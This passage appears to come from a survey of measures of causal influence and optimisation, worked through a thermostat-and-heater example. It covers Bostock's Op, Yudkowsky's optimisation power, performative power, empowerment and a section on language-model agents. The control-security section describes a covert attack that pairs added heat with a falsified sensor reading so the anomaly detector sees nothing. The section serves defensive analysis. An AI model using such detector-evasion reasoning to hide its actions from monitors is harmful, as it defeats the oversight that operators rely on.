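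| Measure | Heater warms the room | Heater vents outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Transfer entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Causal strength | 0.14 | 0 |

Mutual information between the heater's output and the next temperature is nearly six times higher when the heater vents outdoors and has no effect on the room. The present temperature determines the heater's output and helps determine the next temperature, so output and next temperature are related even without a causal link between them. The relationship is stronger when the heater vents outdoors because an unregulated temperature changes more slowly.

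Transfer entropy is a common measure of influence between two series of measurements. It is the information that one series' past gives about the other's present, beyond what the other's own past already gives. Granger causality, from economics, uses the same idea with prediction errors. A perfect thermostat scores zero, because anyone who has the temperature record can work out what the heater did. If a fault adds random flicker to the heater's output, with the same standard deviation as the weather disturbance, transfer entropy rises to 0.5 bits.

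Janzing and colleagues make the same criticism using earlier researchers' example of two devices that copy each other's last bit at every step. Each device completely determines the other, but transfer entropy is zero because each device's own history is enough to predict its next bit. They concede that the example is somewhat unfair, since observation alone couldn't distinguish these devices from two that don't interact. But the problem remains when the copying is imperfect and the difference can be observed. If each copy fails 1% of the time, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.06 bits and a causal strength of 0.92.

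Auconi, Giansanti and Klipp (2019), in *Causal influence in linear response models*, found other problems with mutual information and transfer entropy, using a simple model in which a fluctuating signal drives a response that does not affect the signal. Mutual information was positive in both directions, because the present response carries some information about the signal's future. Transfer entropy was correctly zero from response to signal, but from signal to response it grew without limit as the time lag shrank. The alternative they propose does not cover systems with feedback.

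Srivastava and colleagues recommend using the equations directly when they are known. In the heated room, the derivative of the next temperature with respect to the heater's output is 0.1, even though the transfer entropy is zero.

The causal strength of several arrows together is not always the sum of their individual strengths. If a receiver takes a majority vote among three copies of a message, each carried by its own arrow, cutting any one arrow changes nothing, so each has zero strength. Cutting all three loses the message, so their joint strength is greater than zero.

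### What a component adds of its own

Cutting a wire removes everything it carries, including changes that the component only passed on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) separates the changes a component adds from those it passes on. In the paper's example, train A's delay makes train B late, which makes train C late. The usual question about B is how much less delayed C would be if B had arrived on time. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added to what it inherited from A.

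Calculating a component's intrinsic contribution starts with giving each variable a noise term for whatever its causes don't explain. Substituting the variables' equations into one another then expresses the outcome in terms of the noise terms alone. A component's intrinsic contribution is how much learning its noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome (measured as variance or entropy). This reduction can depend on which other noise terms are already known, so it is averaged over every order in which the terms could be learned, and the contributions then add up to the total uncertainty. Each contribution can be interpreted as the result of an intervention that randomises only what the component adds and leaves its usual response to its causes in place.

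The equation for the settled room already has this form. Adding a heater fault e, the warmth delivered above what the controller commanded, gives y = 0.2d + 0.8r − 0.8n + 0.2e. Suppose d, r, n and e are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees for the weather d and 0.5 degrees for each of the others.

| Source | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.64 | 66% |
| Dial | 0.16 | 16.5% |
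| Sensor error | 0.16 | 16.5% |
| Heater fault | 0.01 | 1% |

The sensor's errors contribute 16 times as much variance as heater faults of the same size. A controller that follows its rule exactly contributes no variance, because it has no noise term. The intrinsic contribution of a regulating component therefore measures its errors, not how much it corrects.

A second example from Janzing and colleagues shows when this is the right quantity. Three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section. Each author's intrinsic contribution is her own section. But the last author could have changed all three sections and the first could have changed only one, so the last had the most influence if we measure influence by what each could have changed. If the first section contains an error, the two later authors may also be to blame for not correcting it. An overseer is usually in the same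 position as those later authors, since her job is to correct other people's work.

The result also depends on the model. An analyst who didn't know about the first author would credit the second with both sections. Even complete records may not be enough to identify the right model, because different equations can produce identical data. If a message is encrypted with a random key, the output is statistically unrelated to the message for anyone without the key. The data would look the same if the output were pure noise, but the message contributes half a bit per bit of output in the encryption model and nothing in the noise model.

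### Unused powers, large changes and rare events

The override switch that nobody presses has no variance, so its Sobol indices, causal strength and intrinsic contribution are all zero. Janzing and colleagues defend this result with the example of a bank's revenue. The driver of the money transporter could steal the cash, but an economist explaining the revenue would count that possibility only if thefts happened with significant probability. This is reasonable for explaining past revenue, but it would be a poor way to decide how closely to supervise the driver.

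In 2013, Janzing and colleagues considered measuring potential influence by channel capacity, the most information that could pass from X to Y under any pattern of inputs. They preferred mutual information, which reflects the inputs that actually occur, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

Local sensitivities can be calculated even if the input has never varied, but they apply only to small changes. On the cold night, when the heater is adding 8 of its possible 15 degrees, the formula implies that turning the dial up by 20 degrees would warm the room by 16, but the heater can add only 7 more. Åström lists such limits on the size and speed of an actuator's response among the fundamental limitations of feedback, and S and T do not include them.

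Variance can also understate the importance of rare events. Francom and Nachtsheim note that Sobol indices summarise uncertainty by variance alone, which leaves out other features of the distribution. For example, if the inputs in the first row of the table of variance shares are normally distributed, and an independent fault also makes the room 10 degrees colder on one night in 10,000, the fault accounts for about 1.2% of the variance but for nearly every night on which the room is more than 5 degrees too cold.

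## How much disturbance a component removes

If a thermostat follows its rule exactly, its share of the variance in room temperature and its intrinsic contribution are both zero, even though the temperature would vary five times as much if the thermostat stopped responding. J Bostock proposed a measure of this effect in posts from 2022 to 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. The measure compares how much of a disturbance reaches the outcome when a component can respond with how much reaches it when the component can't.

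### A free run and a frozen run

The calculation needs three runs of the same system. Run W is what actually happened. In run X, the analyst changes one earlier variable, n, by a tiny amount and lets everything respond. In run Y she makes the same change but freezes the component, A, so that it repeats the outputs it produced in run W. She then compares a later variable, m, across the runs. Writing w, x and y for the value of m in each run,

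Comp(A; n, m) = (x − w) / (y − w),

in the limit as the change to n shrinks to zero. Comp is therefore the sensitivity of m to n with the component free, divided by the same sensitivity with the component frozen. Bostock's measure is

Op(A; n, m) = −ln |Comp(A; n, m)|.

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Op is positive when the component's responses shrink the effect of the change, zero when they make no difference and negative when they enlarge it.

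In the heated room, let n be the weather and m the settled temperature. The sensitivity is 0.2 with the heater free and 1 with it frozen, so Comp is 0.2 and Op is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, or 2.32 bits. Both values are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the two sensitivities involve the same variables and their units cancel in the ratio.

Bostock chose freezing to avoid having to stipulate a "null" action, a way for the component to do nothing. Different null actions give different answers, as the missing heater and the heater with fixed output did, whereas freezing takes the comparison from the run itself. He also wanted a definition that works for a component that acts only once, in a world without uncertainty, and without a universal clock.

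His first attempt still needed probabilities. It used rooms that could be hot, warm or cold, each with a thermostat set to high, low or off. If each setting suits its room at the start, every room is warm one step later, and the remaining uncertainty about room and thermostat together (their entropy) is 1.6 bits. If the settings are first shuffled among the rooms, it is 2.7 bits, so matching the settings to the rooms removes 1.1 bits.

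But that figure depends on the starting distribution. When Bostock started with every combination of room and setting equally likely and let the two interact for a step before measuring, the same thermostat scored zero. He eventually replaced the distribution with a single tiny change, which gives Comp.

### Loop gain and frequency

In a linear loop, Op turns out to be a familiar quantity from control engineering. A disturbance reaches the outcome multiplied by the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), when the component is free, and in full when it is frozen. Comp is then equal to S, and so

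Op = −ln |S| = ln(1 + L).

This step follows from the two definitions and is not one of Bostock's results. It gives 0.69 nats for a loop gain of 1, 1.61 for 4 and 4.61 for 99. Once the gain is high, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats, because it roughly halves the disturbance that gets through.

Op depends on how fast the disturbance changes, because S does. The table gives values calculated from the stepped room's equations for weather that swings regularly between warm and cold.

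| Weather pattern | Swing with heater free ÷ swing with heater frozen | Op (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Repeats every 100 steps | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| Repeats every 24 steps | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Repeats every 12 steps | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Repeats every 6 steps | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Repeats every 4 steps | 1.20 | −0.19 |
| Repeats every 2 steps | 1.27 | −0.24 |

The average of Op over all frequencies, from a lasting change to one that reverses at every step, is exactly zero for any loop gain that leaves the loop stable. Raising the gain from 4 to 8 increases Op to 2.20 for a lasting change, but lowers it to −0.55 for weather that reverses at every step.

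This balance is an instance of Bode's integral, named after Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. For a loop that runs continuously,

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0,

where ω is the frequency and the integral runs from zero to infinity. Replacing −ln |S| with Op shows that the integral of Op is zero too, so a component pays for removing disturbances at some frequencies by amplifying them at others. This is the exact form of the "water-bed effect" that Åström describes.

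The theorem requires the loop to be stable both when closed and when open, and the open loop's response to fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. A room that warms gradually, with a thermostat and heater that react instantly, fails the second condition, and its Op is positive at every frequency. Delays in real sensors and heaters usually restore the trade-off. If the open loop is unstable, as when someone balances a broom on a fingertip, the integral of Op is negative, so amplification outweighs removal.

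The thermostat is still useful even though the average is zero. The room itself smooths out fast changes in the weather, so the thermostat amplifies fast swings that are already small and reduces slow ones that are large. If the weather takes a new, independent value at every step, with a spread of 1 degree, the thermostat still reduces the spread of the room's temperature from 0.23 to 0.12 degrees. But because the average is zero, a single value of Op describes a component only for the kind of disturbance the analyst chose.

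### Bostock's tests

Bostock first tried the measure on a simple thermostat with a target of 25 degrees. At each step, the room's temperature changed by k times the thermostat's last reading of the error. He set k to 0.01 and started the room at 35 degrees. He then shifted that starting temperature by 0.001 degrees and followed the shift for 1,000 steps. The shift shrank towards zero when the thermostat could respond, and stayed at 0.001 degrees when the thermostat was frozen.

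Op grew steadily during the run, and doubling k from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly doubled it. Solving the equations gives about 10.1 nats after 1,000 steps for the thermostat with k = 0.01 and 20.6 for the one with k = 0.02. Adding a very large regular swing in temperature did not change the result, because in a linear system the effect of one disturbance does not depend on the others.

Doubling the thermostat's strength, k, doubles Op when the disturbance is a one-off shift. Each step then removes about 1% of what remains, or 2% with the stronger thermostat, so Op, being a logarithm, grows in proportion to both k and time. In the heated room, the cold weather is a continuing disturbance, and doubling the loop gain from 4 to 8 raises Op only from 1.61 to 2.20. An engineer who studied a briefly opened door could therefore report a much higher Op for the same thermostat than one who studied a cold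 week.

A second test gave the thermostat limited power. It changed the temperature at a constant rate, p, when far from the target, and responded in proportion to the error within a narrow band around the target. Op is zero while the thermostat runs at full power, because two rooms that start at 40 and 40.001 degrees cool at the same rate and the gap between them stays the same. Op rises only when the temperature enters the band.

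Bostock scored the thermostat as a whole by adding up 1 − Comp over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees, measuring the outcome after 10 units of time.

| Power p | Half-width of the band | Integral of 1 − Comp | 2pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.961 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 19.611 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.980 | 10 |

The last column has a simple interpretation. A thermostat that moves the room by p degrees per unit of time can move it by pt degrees in time t, so it can bring to the target any room that starts within pt degrees on either side, a range 2pt wide. The integral gives that range almost exactly, whatever the width of the band. Measuring how much a range of starting temperatures shrinks would also give 2pt, without Op, but it requires assuming that a degree at the start is comparable with a degree at the end. Bostock argued that this assumption is natural for temperatures but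 fails for other systems, such as water running into a plughole.

The integral also fixes a serious problem with Op, which can be zero even when the component has moved the outcome towards its target. The thermostat cools a room from 45 degrees to 35 in 10 units of time, yet Op at that starting point is zero. The same problem occurs in the heated room on a night when d = −25. The heater adds its maximum of 15 degrees and the room settles at −10. One more degree of cold lowers the room by a full degree whether the heater is free or frozen, so Op is zero. If we compare this night with one when d = 0, instead of making a tiny change to d, the temperatures differ by 10 degrees with the heater free and 25 with it frozen. The ratio is 0.4, which corresponds to 0.92 nats.

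### Negative, complex and chaotic values

Bostock then moved to the Lorenz system, which nobody designed to control anything. It is a simplified model of atmospheric convection with three variables, a, b and c, that affect one another. When the parameter ρ is 0.8, all three variables always decay to zero, so an observer might conclude that they regulate each other.

Treating *a* as the component and shifting the starting value of *b* gave negative values of Op for both *b* and *c*. The shifts died away more slowly when *a* was free to respond than when it was frozen. Bostock found the mathematics hard to interpret, but the equations simplify near the resting point, where a higher *b* raises *a*, which pushes *b* back up. A shift in *b* decays at a rate of 1 per unit of time when *a* is frozen, but eventually at only about 0.18 when *a* responds. The system settles in spite of *a*, so the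 negative values of Op are correct.

When c was shifted, the change in c briefly had opposite signs in the free and frozen runs, which made Comp negative and its logarithm complex. Taking the absolute value, as in the definition above, avoids complex values but hides the sign reversal. For example, a thermostat that overcorrects, turning 1 degree of chill into 0.2 degrees of excess warmth, scores 1.61 nats, the same as one that leaves 0.2 degrees of chill.

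The Lorenz system is chaotic at ρ = 28, meaning tiny differences grow until they dominate. Op fluctuated widely but mostly drifted negative, as we would expect when variables amplify each other's differences. Bostock got mostly the same values with starting shifts from a hundred-thousandth down to a ten-millionth, which suggests that the limit in the definition exists even for a chaotic system, at least over the times he simulated. The results are still too erratic to describe the component with a single number.

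All these tests used small simulated systems with known equations. Bostock's stated aim was to apply the measure to neural networks, but nobody appears to have published an application of it to a neural network, a physical control system or an organisation.

### Uncertain disturbances

Op describes one run, but an analyst often has a distribution of disturbances. Bostock's *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* (2024) uses an agent that moves a value 80% of the way to zero, so a past value P becomes a future value F = P − 0.8P = 0.2P. The arithmetic is the same as for the heated room, and Op is 1.61 nats.

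Now let P have a normal distribution with a spread of 1. With the agent working, F has a spread of 0.2. For comparison, Bostock let the agent respond to an independent copy of P, so its actions kept their usual distribution but were independent of the real disturbance. As with the replayed heater, F then has a spread of 1.28. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with the logarithm of its spread, so the two entropies differ by ln(1.28/0.2) = 1.86 nats.

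This is higher than 1.61 because the comparison counts some variation twice, once in the original disturbance and again in the agent's corrections, which have become an extra source of noise. Bostock corrects this by measuring the uncertainty in F when the copy's value is known, averaged over the copy's possible values. When the agent's action is known, only the real disturbance varies, so F has a spread of 1 and the result is again ln(1/0.2) = 1.61.

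The extension requires an agent that senses once and acts once. According to the same post, several sets of arrows into and out of the agent would interfere with splitting P into the disturbance and its copy. A thermostat unrolled over a night has a set of arrows for each step, so the method does not yet cover an ordinary feedback loop. Bostock also left open whether the extension is valid.

### Suppressed and amplified influences

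An analyst can calculate Op for many earlier variables to find out which variables' influence a component suppresses and which variables' influence it carries. In *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* (2023), Bostock calls past variables "victims" of the component if it removes all their local influence on the future. He calls variables "utility-function-like" if they have much less influence when the component is frozen, since they act through the component and help determine what it brings about.

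In the heated room, the weather is nearly a victim, and it would be one under a perfect controller. The dial is in the other group. Turning it up by 1 degree warms the room by 0.8 degrees when the thermostat is free and has no effect when the thermostat is frozen, so Comp is infinite and Op is minus infinity.

Bostock defines a component's "domain" as the future variables from which it removes the victims' influence, and conjectures that a powerful optimiser has a large domain and high values of Op within it. To find a component's boundary, he suggests starting with a wide one and moving variables out one at a time. If moving a variable out shrinks the domain a lot, the variable was probably part of the component, though he warns that this may not always hold. In the room, moving the controller out would leave a heater that only carries out the controller's commands, and freezing the heater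 would still remove all the corrections. The domain would stay the same, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the controller doesn't matter.

Bostock also conjectures, without proof, that an AI can be aligned (made to do what people intend) only if its creators are among the variables whose influence it amplifies.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on the same forum, objected to the word "utility" because a list of the things that change an agent's behaviour does not show what the agent does with them. Both teams in a football match respond to the position of the ball, but they want to move it in opposite directions. The reply under the post classes the ball as a victim, because the players force it towards a goal and its present position is little help in predicting where it will be much later. The position of the opponents' goal belongs in the utility-like group, since each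 team's aims refer to it.

The reply resolves the ball example but doesn't answer the objection. Suppose an electrician wires the dial backwards, so that turning it up by 1 degree cools the room by 0.8 degrees. The room's equation becomes y = 0.2d − 0.8r, but Op is still 1.61 nats for the weather and minus infinity for the dial. Op is also minus infinity for the sensor's error, because that error too acts only through the thermostat. Op therefore cannot distinguish an occupant who sets the temperature from a fault that shifts it or a person who tampers with the sensor. It identifies the channels through which someone could steer the component, but working out who should steer it requires other information.

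### Stuck, perfect and misdirected heaters

A heater stuck on full makes the room 15 degrees warmer than usual but doesn't respond to anything, so freezing it has no effect and Op is zero. Zero is correct because the heater removes no disturbance, but an analyst looking for the cause of an overheated room would need the realised effect.

At the other extreme, a thermostat that also responds to accumulated past error can return the room exactly to the set point after any lasting change in the weather that its heater can handle. Every thermostat that does this has an infinite Op for such changes, whether its heater can add 2 degrees or 50, so Op cannot be used to rank them. Comp is easier to work with here because it is zero, and Bostock's integral of 1 − Comp remains finite.

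Op also doesn't take a target into account. If the sensor reads 5 degrees too warm, the room settles at y = 0.2d − 4. The thermostat now holds the room about 4 degrees too cold, but it still removes four fifths of every disturbance and scores 1.61 nats.

Op is also limited by its use of derivatives, which exist only for variables that can change by small amounts. A clerk who approves or stops each recommendation has no such variable. Measuring her influence requires a version of Op based on probabilities, but the existing extension doesn't allow for an overseer who acts repeatedly. Op becomes harder to interpret when several controllers respond to the same disturbance, because the others may take over when one is frozen.

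### Measuring optimisation in bits

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimising system, as *Defining optimization*, an undated web page on research into the subject, acknowledges. The oldest measure in this literature looks at where the system ends up and ignores how it responds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of all possible outcomes and a probability for each one when no optimiser is at work. The score is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, converted to bits:

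optimisation power = log₂(1 / probability of doing at least as well by default).

An outcome in the top quarter scores 2 bits, and one in the top thousandth scores about 10.

Suppose we rank temperatures by their closeness to the set point in the mild season, when the weather disturbance d has a spread of 1 degree. On a night when d = 1, the thermostat holds the room 0.2 degrees from the set point. With the heater fixed at its usual output, the room would be that close on 16% of nights, so the score is 2.7 bits. On a night when d = 0.1, the room is 0.02 degrees away and the score is 6.0 bits. The thermostat reduces the disturbance by a factor of five on both nights, so the second score is higher only because the disturbance was smaller.

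The number of bits credited to a component depends heavily on the default probabilities. Suppose that nights in a colder place average 10 degrees below the set point, with the same spread of 1 degree, and a heater adds a constant 10 degrees without responding to anything. Its Op is zero whichever default is used. But on a night when the room ends 1 degree from the set point, the heater is credited with about 63 bits if the default is an unheated room, and only 0.55 if the default includes the usual heating.

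Yudkowsky presents the score as a measure of surprise, relative to what someone would expect if there were no optimisation. The score depends on how outcomes are ranked, and anyone can choose a ranking after the event that gives a random string of coin flips a high score. He argues that attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what the system does and no simpler description works as well. For example, a coin that always lands on heads can be described more simply without a goal.

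One commenter on the post pointed out that the score does not account for the number of attempts, so a lucky first guess and a trillion trials get the same score if they reach the same result. Another observed that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If every known optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was at work, even though only about one random outcome in a thousand is that good.

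A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If the pipes freeze at 5 degrees below the set point, 4.9 and 5.1 degrees below are close in the ranking but have very different consequences. A utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value, could express this difference. Utilities have no natural zero, so the analyst has to measure them from some reference point. If she uses the worst possible outcome, she can change the score by adding an imaginary disaster that never occurs. As she makes the disaster worse, the real outcomes all look almost equally good by comparison, and the score approaches the one based on the ranking.

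*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without using the ranking or the default probabilities. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. A satellite in orbit does not meet the definition, because it has no tendency to return to its orbit after being nudged out of it.

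The definition applies to a whole system, and Flint deliberately avoids separating the part that optimises from the part it optimises, so the definition is a poor guide to one component's influence. The Lorenz system at ρ = 0.8 qualifies because it returns to zero after any shift, even though a slows the return of b. Flint does suggest asking how far the two parts can be separated. A robot moving a vase has a distinct engine, while a tree does not. People can disturb the vase freely, but a small change to the robot may disable it. He also asks how small a change would give the system a different target. Turning the dial is enough for the heated room, but a ball in a valley will roll to the bottom unless someone reshapes the valley.

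*Draft: The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023) keeps Yudkowsky's measure in bits but corrects for what would have happened anyway. The analyst calculates how far a system moves up the ranking on average, over a set of starting conditions, and credits a particular run only with the difference from that average. The table applies a similar correction to the heated room in the mild season, taking the average score over many nights and subtracting the room's average score with its heater held fixed, which is 1.4 bits.

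| Heater | Settled temperature | Op for the weather (nats) | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at usual output | y = d | 0 | 0 |
| Working thermostat | y = 0.2d | 1.61 | 2.1 |
| Thermostat with sensor reading 5 degrees too warm | y = 0.2d − 4 | 1.61 | −1.4 |
| Stuck on full | y = d + 15 | 0 | −1.4 |

For the working thermostat the two measures nearly agree, since 1.61 nats is 2.3 bits. They differ when the room is steady at the wrong temperature. An analyst who doesn't know a component's target can use Op to find out whether it is stabilising something. If she has a target in mind, she can use the score in bits to find out whether the component helps to reach it, but not whether it does so by responding or by luck.

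The measures also differ on the bottle cap. Altair suggests that the corrected score lets people discuss bottle caps as optimisers more precisely, since a cap keeps in water that would otherwise spill. A commenter on the draft replied that a cap is not an optimiser for a different reason: it stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change. Op gives the cap zero, consistent with the comment, which puts caps below thermostats, as Demski had hoped in *Selection vs Control*.

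Altair also proposes a test for locating an optimiser inside a larger system. The analyst alters one small part at a time, runs the system again and checks whether it still reaches a highly ranked state. If altering a part ruins the result, the optimiser is probably there. Altair's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which some patterns repeatedly produce small moving shapes. Altering certain cells of such a pattern would destroy it, but the pattern would repair damage to others. The test would find no single location for a process such as evolution, because life would eventually refill any cleared square mile.

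This test changes the component itself, while Op holds the component's outputs fixed and changes something else. This test can therefore pick out parts that a system merely needs. In Altair's example, altering empty cells creates a new pattern that drifts across the grid and destroys the optimiser. Those cells were not part of the optimiser, but it depended on their staying empty. In the heated room, cutting the power cable would ruin the result as surely as removing the controller, but the cable never responds to the temperature.

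## The largest effect a component could have

Sobol indices, causal strength and Op are all zero for an override that nobody has ever used. To find out what such a component could do, an analyst has to consider actions that are not in the records and look for the one with the largest effect.

Suppose the heated room has an emergency override that switches on a second heater and adds 5 degrees of warmth. Years of logs show no use of it. An analyst might estimate its effect from how the room responds to small changes in heating. The loop reduces those changes to a fifth of their size, so she would predict a shift of 5 × 0.2 = 1 degree.

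Her prediction assumes that the thermostat can cut the main heater's output by 4 degrees. Suppose the main heater's usual output supplies only 2 degrees. On a mild night with d = 0, the thermostat turns the main heater off, which offsets 2 of the 5 degrees, and the room ends up 3 degrees too warm. The small-change formula holds for pushes of up to 2.5 degrees. Beyond that, the main heater is already off, so each additional degree of push warms the room by a full degree.

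The result also depends on the weather, because the weather determines how much heat the thermostat can still withhold.

| Night | Deviation without override | Deviation with override | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (d = −10) | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Mild (d = 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Warm (d = 5) | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The formula is right on the cold night, when the main heater is running at high output and can cut back, but not on the warm night, when it is already off. The effect also depends on the period. In the stepped version of the room, the override warms the room on a mild night by 0.5 degrees after one step and about 1.2 after four. A maximum effect therefore needs a stated starting point and period as well as a list of actions.

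### Performative power

A company that runs a recommendation algorithm is in a feedback loop with its users, because the algorithm learns from their behaviour and their behaviour responds to the algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define the company's power over these people as the largest average change it could cause in their data:

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

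F is the set of actions open to the company, such as the algorithms it could deploy, and N is the number of participants. Participant u's data are currently z(u) and would be z_f(u) if the company took action f. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance, dist, between the two. E is the average over chance. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no action's effect exceeds. If one action has the largest effect, the supremum equals that effect.

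The choice of participants and distance determines which relationship the number describes. For a video platform, the participants could be creators, with the distance comparing the content of their videos, or viewers, with the distance comparing the hours they spend on radical content. Changes in opposite directions do not cancel. If a new algorithm made half of the viewers watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, average viewing time would stay the same, but the algorithm would count as causing a change of 1 hour.

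The supremum is at least as large as the effect of any single action in the set, so an experiment on one feasible action gives a lower bound. The experimenter doesn't need to find the action with the largest effect or know the company's goal. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising, which estimated that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing. Advertisements in the second slot received about 0.0233 clicks per showing, so the gain was 21%. A search company can swap the two advertisements, so its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048. Extending this result to all viewers at once assumes that the advertisements one viewer sees do not affect what another viewer clicks.

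This bound allows only adjustments to the advertisements' scores that are just large enough to swap the top two. If the company can also leave the second slot empty, it can remove all 0.0233 clicks that the advertisement there would have received, which is nearly five times the bound. Allowing more actions can raise performative power but never lower it.

An upper bound requires an argument that covers every action the component could take. Hardt and colleagues derive such a bound in a model where people change their behaviour to win an algorithm's approval only if approval is worth the cost. Suppose approval is worth $50 to a video creator and her best alternative is worth $30. She will spend at most $20 on changing her videos, whatever the algorithm rewards. If the distance between two sets of videos is the cost of turning one into the other, no algorithm can move her more than $20 from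 the videos she would have made anyway. Replacing one algorithm with another can therefore move her by at most $40, because she could go $20 back to where she started and then $20 in a new direction.

In this model, even a monopoly has no performative power if its service is no better than the alternatives. A company with a better service gains the most power by setting a separate rule for each person, since it can then move everyone as far as their budgets allow.

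Competition can reduce performative power to zero. In the model's competitive version, two companies offer equivalent services and each participant picks whichever gives her the better deal. If one company makes its standard stricter, participants go to the other and have no reason to change their behaviour. Relaxing the standard would still change their behaviour, but competition has already pushed the standard down to the lowest level at which the company avoids a loss. Hardt and colleagues count only actions that avoid a loss, so neither company has any power left. A company willing to lose money could relax its standard further, so it would still have some power.

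A company can improve its predictions by modelling existing behaviour better or by steering people to be more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy from steering is at most proportional to performative power, P, so a company with little power does nearly as well by taking behaviour as given. They treat a high P as a reason to investigate but don't equate it with harm, which depends on how the changes affect people.

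### Damage for a given visible trace

Control engineers similarly study how large an effect an intruder could have. Many control systems send sensor readings and commands over a network, where an intruder could alter them. A detector compares each reading with the prediction of a model of the system and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. According to *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), most researchers assume that the intruder knows the whole system, including the threshold. Real intruders usually know less, so the assumption gives a worst-case benchmark.

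*Efficiently Computing the Cyclic Output-to-Output Gain* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2025) defines Teixeira and colleagues' output-to-output gain as the most damage an attack can do while leaving a total trace of at most one unit in the detector. Damage and trace are both sums of squared deviations over time. Limiting the size of the attack instead of its trace gives the H-infinity norm, an older measure of the most that a system can amplify an input.

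Suppose the weather is steady and the heated room has a detector that predicts the temperature from the thermostat's commands. The table shows the results of three attacks after the system settles.

| Attack | Change in room temperature | Mismatch at the detector | Change per degree of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 degree of heat at the heater | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Make the sensor read 1 degree too warm | −0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
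| Add 1 degree of heat and make the sensor read 1 degree too cool | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |

The detector receives the same reading and command in the first two cases, although the sensor attack does four times as much damage. In the third case, the false reading hides the added heat from the thermostat and the detector, so the intruder can add as much as the equipment allows. Anand and colleagues call this a covert attack and note that it is provably undetectable if the intruder has full knowledge of the system.

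An intruder can also choose the timing. In the stepped room, alternately adding and removing heat makes the temperature swing by 1.27 degrees for every degree of mismatch, compared with 0.2 for a lasting push. But producing 1 degree of mismatch this way takes 19 degrees of heat in each direction, which is more than the room's heater can deliver. A gain that limits only the trace ignores the size of the attack. Arnström and Teixeira propose a version that also counts a small fraction of that size towards the limit. They introduced it to allow a faster computing method, but it also reduces the score of fast attacks. In their test on a model of four connected water tanks, the new version was finite for an attack on one actuator, where the original gain was unbounded. The two versions agreed for a physical attack on one of the tanks.

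For systems with linear equations, an analyst can compute these gains without trying each attack. The result is an upper bound for the model. It also covers faults, because an accidental signal through the same channels can't do more damage while leaving the same trace. The bound doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Anand and colleagues suggest estimating that from the smallest number of components an intruder would have to compromise. In the heated room, the covert attack requires compromising two components, and each of the other attacks requires one.

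### Empowerment

Performative power and worst-case gains both require the analyst to decide what counts as a large change. Empowerment avoids this choice by counting how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, describe it as the greatest effect an agent could have on its environment from a given state. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions A to what it later observes, S:

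empowerment(s) = max over π of I(A; S | s).

I is mutual information, s is the present state and π is any probability distribution over the available sequences of actions. If an agent can choose among four heater settings, each of which always leads to a different temperature, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the settings lead to the same temperature, only three outcomes remain and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

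The maximum is over everything the agent could do, so the unused override has a positive score. Its two positions lead to two distinguishable temperatures, which gives it 1 bit. Empowerment counts options without measuring how much each one matters, so the override would still score 1 bit if it warmed the room by 30 degrees, or by any other amount the sensor could reliably detect.

In the original definition, the agent chooses all its actions in advance and can't react to what happens along the way. Tiomkin and colleagues argue that this underestimates control in noisy environments. In the heated room, suppose an operator aims for one of three temperatures 2 degrees apart, and the weather has a spread of 1 degree. If she fixes the heater's output in advance, the room ends up closer to a wrong target on about one night in five. If a thermostat with a loop gain of 4 corrects for the weather,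 and its dial is calibrated to reach each target on an average night, this happens on less than one night in a million.

Their version, process empowerment, therefore lets the agent choose between policies, which are rules for reacting to what it observes. It agrees with the original definition when chance plays no part. So far it covers only environments with discrete states and actions.

### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

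Calculating a channel capacity requires knowing how every possible action would turn out, which is impractical for an AI agent that browses the web and writes free text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) instead uses recordings of what agents did. Its algorithm, EELMA, estimates "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely.

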